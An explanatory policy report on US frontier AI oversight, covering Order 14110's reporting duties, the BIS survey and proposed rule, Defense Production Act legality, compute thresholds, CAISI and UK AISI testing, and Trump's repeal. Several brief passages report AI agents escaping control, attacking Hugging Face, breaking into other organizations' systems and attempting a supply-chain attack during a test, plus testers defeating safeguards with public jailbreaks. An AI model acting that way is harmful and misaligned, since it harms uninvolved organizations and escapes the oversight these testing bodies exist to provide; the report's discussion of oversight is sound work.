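Biden told the commerce secretary to propose rules with two main duties. The first would require a cloud company to report the customer's identity and the training run each time a foreign person used its services to train a large model with capabilities that could help in a cyberattack. Until the secretary set another test, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the order's other threshold. A cloud company would not have had to report a foreign customer that trained for longer on a cluster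 too slow to meet that threshold, although an American developer that did the same would have had to report.

The other duty concerned foreign resellers, which buy computing from American providers and sell it on. An American provider would have to cut off any reseller that didn't report its foreign customers' training runs. Resellers would also have to verify who their foreign customers were, which meant recording their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which they used their accounts.

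Commerce proposed a rule within three months of the order. The White House said in January 2024 that, if finalized as proposed, the rule would require cloud companies to alert the government when foreign clients trained the most powerful models. Commerce had not finalized it when Biden left office. Cloud companies might have found it hard to apply. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it can't always tell whether the customer is training one large model, training many small ones or answering users' questions.

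### The January 2024 survey

The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from American developers. That was too little time to write a regulation and take public comments on it. BIS instead used its existing power to send companies a mandatory survey.

BIS issued the survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It has not published their names. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose information about their future large models.

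Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University the same day that the survey required companies to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety results, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*. Taken literally, her description covered many more models than the order did, since companies train many language models using far fewer than 10^26 operations. She did not say what the government might do with the information.

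The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called this a "pilot survey", but answering it was compulsory. Its *Industrial Base Surveys* sets out the general rules. Everyone who receives a survey must answer it completely and on time, without substituting totals for details BIS has requested. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks. A company can't withhold information because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer, since the duty under the DPA overrides private contracts. The companies that made voluntary commitments in September 2023 had reserved the right to do so. BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. This could matter for AI because new laboratories raise enormous sums within months of opening.

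If a company refuses to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order an answer, and a company that disobeys the order is in contempt. Willful refusal can also bring the DPA's $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Officials who willfully leak a company's confidential answers face the same criminal penalties.

The survey bound only the developers who received it, so any that BIS didn't know about or left off its list had no duty to come forward. The public also learned very little. By July 2024, Commerce had released no further details of the requirements and had not yet proposed a rule, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

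### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It would have replaced the survey with a standing duty. Any American company, citizen or permanent resident, and anyone located in the United States, would have had to contact BIS once they reached a threshold, without waiting for a letter. The proposal counted universities and research centers as companies. It kept the general threshold for models but changed the test for clusters.

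| | Order 14110's temporary test | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No restriction |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
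| Schedule | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

Dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center closed a loophole in the order, under which an owner could have split a large cluster between two neighboring buildings and perhaps avoided reporting either half. The higher threshold for network speed probably excluded many older clusters, because 300 gigabits falls between the 200-gigabit links common with Nvidia's A100 chips and the 400-gigabit links common with H100s.

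BIS also proposed rules for counting operations. Chip speeds would be measured without sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity, and leaving it out halves the official speed of an H100. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as it does in the formula above. BIS defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a model that has already learned from its main data. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the proposal didn't make clear whether a developer had to add up separate runs on the same model. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which also uses 10^26, explicitly includes later fine-tuning in the total.

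A developer would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October about any reportable training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

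The questions would have covered the three subjects in Order 14110, plus a fourth, which was "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models and any activities or risks that concerned national security. This fourth subject would have let BIS ask about almost anything. BIS listed it among the subjects that the order required, but the order does not include it.

The proposal's main benefit would have been advance notice, because a training run can finish well before the next quarterly report. A developer that decided on April 20 to begin a 29-day run on May 1 would finish around May 30 but not notify BIS until July 15, and BIS might not have its answers until mid-August. By then the model could have been on sale for weeks. Frontier developers usually plan their largest runs well ahead, so BIS would probably have heard about most of them earlier, but the rule would have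 given it no power to delay them.

BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies, and noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if split equally among 15. This is a small burden for firms that spend over $100 million on a single training run.

Some groups wanted the rule to require more. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called quarterly reports a good first step but of limited use without more context, and pointed to the safety and security protocols that the leading companies had already developed. The institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, also wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior within a week of discovering it.

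Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS did not issue a final rule in the little more than three months left in Biden's term. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industry surveys, but in July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still ended that part at section 702.6.

BIS's general survey power comes from the DPA and a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers to the Commerce Department, so it doesn't depend on Order 14110. A later administration could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new executive order, as long as the Act allows it. The power might outlast the Act. Section 705 gives it to the president while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the section also has its own termination date.

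### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Lawfare points out that Biden used the Defense Production Act's power to collect information rather than its power to make companies accept government orders. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president decide which reports are "necessary or appropriate" under the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

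The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long used this power to survey particular industries. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez defended the AI rule as a continuation of that work. The Institute for Law & AI found that BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

To justify the rule under this statute, BIS had to connect each question to military supply; worry about dangerous AI was not enough by itself. In the Federal Register, it argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make their products much better. By BIS's reasoning, the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, in case it had to encourage production. It also needed safety results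 because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. It needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry could prepare for enemies who used them.

Some of this looks like safety policy rewritten to fit a procurement statute. For example, testing whether a chatbot can copy itself isn't an obvious part of buying military equipment. The defense rationale is still plausible, especially for hacking, because the military could use a capable model or be attacked with one.

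Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality soon after Biden signed it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called it an overreach. Some critics argued that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction, and others that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments "legally dubious". Section 4.2 did not restrict what anyone could build, and the Act's statement of policy expressly covers peacetime.

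Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes a more careful case against using the Defense Production Act for the reporting rule. Mehra was then a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets. She accepts that the Act's wording on reports is broad, but argues that it allows only what helps to enforce or administer the Act, which is meant to secure the goods the country needs for its defense. Presidents have used it to expand mining during the Korean War, speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI is not in short supply, and the order required developers to provide knowledge instead of goods. Mehra would apply a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals case about purchasing rules, which requires a president to show a close connection between an order and the purposes of the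 statute behind it. She also thinks that a court might apply the major questions doctrine.

Mehra faults the reporting duty for resting on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening sections on general policy. Section 4.2 has its own statement of purpose, which refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and its temporary list of tests covers weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication. Her point about supply is stronger, but a government can hardly know whether a shortage is coming if it may ask questions only after one has arrived. The 2003 amendment seems to allow questions before a shortage.

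Order 14110's requirement to report indefinitely is harder to defend. Earlier surveys, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, each covered an industry at a single point in time. The institute also notes that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data about American industry, because he thought it would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in the businesses involved. His objection has no legal force, but it shows how unusual Biden's use of the power was.

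BIS replied that a field changing this fast needs "an ongoing assessment". The statute partly supports this, since it lets the president require reports and record-keeping without a time limit. But it also requires officials to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before they begin, and to make sure that no adequate data is available elsewhere. A permanent duty to answer open-ended questions about "other information" fits those conditions poorly. BIS would probably have had a good chance of defending a regular survey with fixed questions, but less chance of defending its whole proposal.

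Mehra disagrees with the rule's defenders less than it first seems. She thinks courts would probably let Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, if he tied the requirement to specific threats and real defense needs. Her objection is therefore mainly to Biden's reasons and the breadth of his demands.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) offers weaker legal support for demanding a model itself than for demanding a report about it. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether Trump could force developers to submit models for vetting before release. They concluded that such a demand "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities" and recommended voluntary testing. They also describe the Act's power to collect information as minor and administrative. A court that agreed might read that power narrowly even for written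 reports.

No court ruled on whether the reporting rule was legal. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the companies with the best standing to sue had little reason to. They had already publicly promised to do most of the testing, the paperwork cost little, and suing to avoid telling the government about tests for bioweapons risks would have looked terrible.

### Compute as a trigger

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a research group, to the bureau's use of computing thresholds, the order's trigger for reporting.

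With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether the rule will apply, because it must first decide how many chips to use and for how long. A test of the model's abilities can't be run until the model exists. Officials can also check a claim about compute against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills, whereas a developer can make a model look weaker by testing it carelessly. Because 10^26 operations cost so much, the threshold left out universities and small companies without an explicit exemption.

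The reporting threshold is much less reliable as a measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 as the basis for R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several difficult tests. An American company could have built the same model without reporting anything to BIS, unless it also owned a computing cluster large enough to fall under the rule.

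R1 is one of a class of models that work through a problem at length before answering. These models get better results by using more compute on each question, which does not count as training. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. This gives the small model some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. Neither the order nor the BIS proposal explained whether the large model's training should count toward the small model's total.

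A model's danger also depends on its subject. A model that designs proteins might help someone make a toxin even if it can't hold a conversation. The order set a lower threshold for biology models, which implies that one number can't measure every kind of risk, but it set no lower threshold for models that specialize in hacking. Performing 10^26 operations also costs less every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more companies and more ordinary products.

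Biden's order required the commerce secretary to update the conditions for reporting regularly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the updates to limit the number of companies covered. But raising the threshold to exempt ordinary products would also have exempted more small, capable models, and lowering it to cover those models would have required reports from many developers whose models pose no special risk.

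A false alarm under Order 14110's compute threshold did little harm, because a developer whose harmless model crossed it only had to file some paperwork. A threshold that decided which models a company could sell would need to be more accurate, because each mistake would either block a harmless product or let a dangerous one through. Compute was a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, and the red-team results were supposed to show whether a model was dangerous. The threshold's main weakness was that the government would have received no results for dangerous models that fell below it. Trump's order of June 2026 instead uses a classified test of cyber capability, which avoids this problem for hacking, but officials can't learn much from it about a model that is still in training.

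Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

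## Government testing of unreleased models, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 ended Biden's plan for regular reports from developers, but the US AI Safety Institute stayed open. The Commerce Department had set up the institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on testing. Order 14110 did not create the institute by name, so the department could keep it. The institute has since changed its name twice and still tests models before companies release them.

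### A testing office inside the standards agency

The department put the institute in NIST, which maintains the country's official measurements and writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. NIST doesn't license products or punish companies that ignore its advice. Its scientists know a lot about designing reliable tests, but no law required developers to give them models to test.

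The institute therefore had to ask developers for access to their models. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the government and the industry, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a type of document that *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

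The main benefit for developers was expert criticism of a product before its release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The government got an early look at what the models could do, but no veto over their release. A developer could release a model while the tests were still running, ignore the suggestions, or leave the arrangement.

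NIST's announcement gives no confidentiality terms and no deadline for handing over a model. A company that shares an unreleased model is trusting officials with a trade secret. It has some legal protection even without a contract, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The law also makes it hard for the institute to publish its findings without the company's consent.

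### Two joint tests in late 2024

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, according to the British institute. They published two joint evaluations that year, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19 and one of OpenAI's o1 on December 18.

The Claude tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared Claude with earlier models. The American testers gave it 40 public hacking puzzles, and it solved 32.5 percent, slightly below the best earlier model's 35 percent. They also asked it to improve small machine-learning systems, scoring the results from 0 for no improvement to 100 for the best human result. Claude averaged 57, against 48 for the best earlier model. In most cases the testers got around its safeguards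 with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals.

The tests of OpenAI's o1 covered the same subjects except safeguards. The model solved 45 percent of the 40 hacking puzzles, including three on cryptography that none of the comparison models solved. It did about as well as the best of them at improving machine-learning systems.

The testers did not decide whether either model was safe to sell. They had limited time, and they compared the models with one another because there was no agreed score at which a model would count as too dangerous. The public saw the results only after the models had been released, on October 22 for Anthropic's upgraded Claude and December 5 for OpenAI's o1.

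### A new name and a narrower mission

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute, however, had never had the power to limit anyone. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February.

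CAISI's new mission focuses on national security. It tests whether models can help with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control or misuse a system, and tracks how American models compare with foreign ones. The center also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, an unusual task for a safety tester, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center has had that name since September 2026, when Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

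CAISI remained in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements and continued testing unreleased models. Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the center's core function had hardly changed. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger oversight, welcomed the 2025 mission and asked Congress to give the center enough money and authority to carry it out.

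CAISI's mission is weakest on loss of control. The center's job is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemistry. Its mission mentions covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems, although American companies' own agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026. CAISI has still begun to work on loss of control. In the fall of 2026, according to NIST, it published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing.

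### The 2026 agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not specify which terms changed. Tom's Hardware described the five companies as all the major American frontier developers, but that list leaves out Meta.

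Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. If an ordinary version refused to explain how to attack a power station, testers could not tell from the refusal whether the model was capable of doing so.

The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, where officials can ask models questions that contain secrets about weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

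CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This total seems to include tests on models already on the market, so it doesn't show how often the center saw a model early enough for the developer to fix problems. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a website section about the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

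### What a published evaluation contains

CAISI's most detailed recent evaluation is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which NIST released on July 17. It examines an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had published a month earlier. CAISI downloaded the model's publicly available weights and ran it on its own cloud servers.

It compared GLM-5.2 with American models that had their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. The American models still had their training to refuse dangerous requests. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

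| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking a browser engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

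ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each of 16 steps, from making the program crash to running an attacker's own code.

Two of the software tests show why a government might want private tests. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so its problems can end up in a model's training data, and GLM-5.2 scored within six points of GPT-5.5 on it. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind. The tests involve different tasks, so leaked problems may explain only part of the difference between the two gaps. Even so, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test of its own, although Z.ai had placed the model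 between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

To combine results from many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so that solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. On the resulting scale, a model that is 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving a given task:

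odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If the weaker model has a 50 percent chance, its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability. In a separate study of hacking, AISI put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the American frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If those estimates are right, holding back an American model because of its hacking ability would give defenders only a few months before anyone could download a model with similar ability.

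The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without the criminal language. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI points out that these scores understate the danger because anyone running the model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

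### Unpublished results and a missing director

The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the center was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Yet the GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, as did a joint test with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. The center has also kept publishing its methods. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked in November for comments on draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

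The halt may therefore apply mainly to American models. Keeping some of those results secret is reasonable, since a report on an unpatched weakness would help attackers. But a company choosing between an American and a Chinese model can now learn more from the US government about the Chinese one.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly because officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director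 in November.

CAISI is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, and a two-year loan from a government technology fund brings this to about $15 million in 2026. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times the size. CAISI's budget is also tiny compared with those of the companies whose models it examines. Still, Transformer found that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI.

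CAISI had good staff but little influence in June 2026, when the government restricted two Anthropic models. It seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the decision. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and if the results stay secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell.

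### Whether American or British testers go first

AISI depends on the same few companies for access, and it lost some of that access in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute a copy. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic told AISI that no organization outside the United States had the model.

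Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House wanted time to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy was either new or allowed British testing after the Americans had finished.

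The dispute eased within weeks. On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal by Washington. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not list the other models or say whether British testers would start alongside the Americans or after them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

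A tester who gets a model late has less time to find problems before customers start using it, so delaying AISI's access could also hurt American users. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but AISI clearly found weaknesses the companies thought worth fixing or disclosing.

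Security is another argument for limiting who handles these models. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The incident is a reason for stricter precautions at any testing body, including American ones, but none of the reports on the White House request connect the request to it.

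### The case for voluntary testing

The best argument for the voluntary system is how much the companies hand over. Besides a copy of the model, testers need versions without safeguards, and often help from the engineers who know how to get the best performance out of it. A company under a legal order could supply only what the order specified. Voluntary terms are also quicker to change than a regulation, and NIST designed the 2026 agreements to be flexible for this reason.

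Companies have their own reasons to take part. Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, argued that testing builds trust and helps the company stay ahead of criminal misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. That is believable, though a company would naturally prefer voluntary testing to mandatory testing.

If a company's interests change, for example because it is rushing to beat a rival, it could give testers two days instead of two weeks, or skip them for one release, as Anthropic did with AISI. It could also release a model despite an alarming test result, and its agreement with CAISI would impose no penalty. A separate White House testing framework, which officials finalized in August but have not published, might add some pressure, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,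 but it is also voluntary.

AISI's record suggests that testing can improve without compulsion. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, yet with more money, more staff and closer ties to the rest of its government, it has been more influential. In the short run, a bigger budget and a secure director would probably improve American testing more than a legal right to demand models that CAISI has too few people to examine. Neither would deal with a developer that ignores a bad result, because Congress would have to give someone the power to delay a release.

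The bills under discussion in mid-2026 did not go that far. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's existing tasks into law, making it harder for a future administration to close the center. It would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget rule allowed, and order a study of moving the center out of NIST. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. Neither proposal had become law by July, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

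## Trump's 2025 repeal and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancels 78 orders and memoranda on subjects including Covid-19 and oil leasing. Biden's AI order is 59th on the list. In the opening section, Trump blames diversity programs, open borders and climate policy for the country's problems and does not mention AI.

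Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to find and undo what agencies had done under Biden's order, and to write an action plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI.

### What the two orders did in law

Order 14148 withdrew Biden's instructions to agencies but did not automatically cancel the rules and guidance they had already issued. Order 14179 required three White House advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct American "AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

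Under this last condition, an agency still had to use the usual rulemaking process to repeal a final rule. Until it finished, it had to grant whatever exemptions the old policy allowed. The advisers did not have to publish a list of what they found, so outsiders have to trace what happened to each measure.

Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on January 20, ending the legal duties it imposed. It also started a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda, including one on AI from October 2024, but did not revoke them. The White House announced that Order 14179 revoked Biden's order, but Order 14179 contains no revocation clause and refers to Biden's order as already revoked.

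### What ended and what survived

The main requirement the repeal ended was that developers report on their largest models and computing clusters. BIS had enforced it only through its January 2024 survey, which companies had presumably answered long before the repeal. Neither of Trump's orders told BIS to destroy the answers, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to ask for more. Less than a month after the repeal, xAI released Grok 3, probably the first public model above the reporting threshold. The company had no announced testing agreement with the government until May 2026.

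Two draft rules had never taken effect. The first was BIS's proposal to require quarterly reports, which rested mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The repeal removed the order but left the Act in place, so BIS could still write a similar rule if a president wanted one.

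The other draft would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. Its legal basis also partly survived. On March 17, 2025, Trump notified Congress that the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect" (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Order 14148's list of 78 rescissions did not include his own 2021 order on cloud customers. The Commerce Department could therefore still require cloud companies to check who their customers are, but Biden's instruction to make them report training runs was no longer in force.

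Several arrangements continued because they had never depended on Biden's order. They included the companies' 2023 promises, the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Congress had asked for the framework in a 2020 law, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing.

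The administration had to end other Biden policies one at a time. The January 2025 export rule on chips and some model weights rested on export-control law, and BIS announced only in May that it would rescind it. Biden's order on building AI data centers lasted until July 23, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal code.

### The argument over the repeal

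The administration argued that Biden's order was holding companies back. The fact sheet for Order 14179, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), calls Biden's order "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and objects to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. The White House was still using similar language in June 2026, when *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) welcomed the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and announced an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their models.

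This is an exaggerated account of a reporting rule that would have meant some paperwork for a few large companies.

Supporters of the repeal have a better argument about where the rule might have led. In the Action Plan, the administration wrote that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That fear was reasonable, because a government that knows about every large training run can easily start attaching conditions to them, and Biden's White House had described the 2023 commitments as a bridge to further action. Rules written before anyone knows which dangers are real may also target the wrong ones, and slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), said in his written testimony to the House in January 2026, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, that America's comfortable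 lead of 2020 had shrunk significantly by 2024 (Kratsios, 2026).

Kratsios prefers to regulate particular uses of AI through the agencies that already oversee them. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would handle medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration drones, according to Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026), a transcript of the hearing. This works well for products that already have a regulator, but less well for a general-purpose model that can help with a cyberattack, because no federal agency is responsible for regulating such models.

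Democrats at the hearing thought the administration was neglecting the dangers. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". George Whitesides of California asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves, and said it was "probably irresponsible not to have a plan". Kratsios answered that the government should fund research on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven" could do more harm than good.

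This answer is weak because Biden's reporting rule was partly a way to find out which harms were hypothetical. Six months after the hearing, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Biden's order would probably not have prevented this, since it only required reports, but its definition of a dangerous model already included escape from human control.

### The Action Plan on frontier risk

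The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The 23-page plan was written by Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research center CSET. The law firm Skadden counted more than 90 federal actions in its *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Most concern data centers, energy, exports, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

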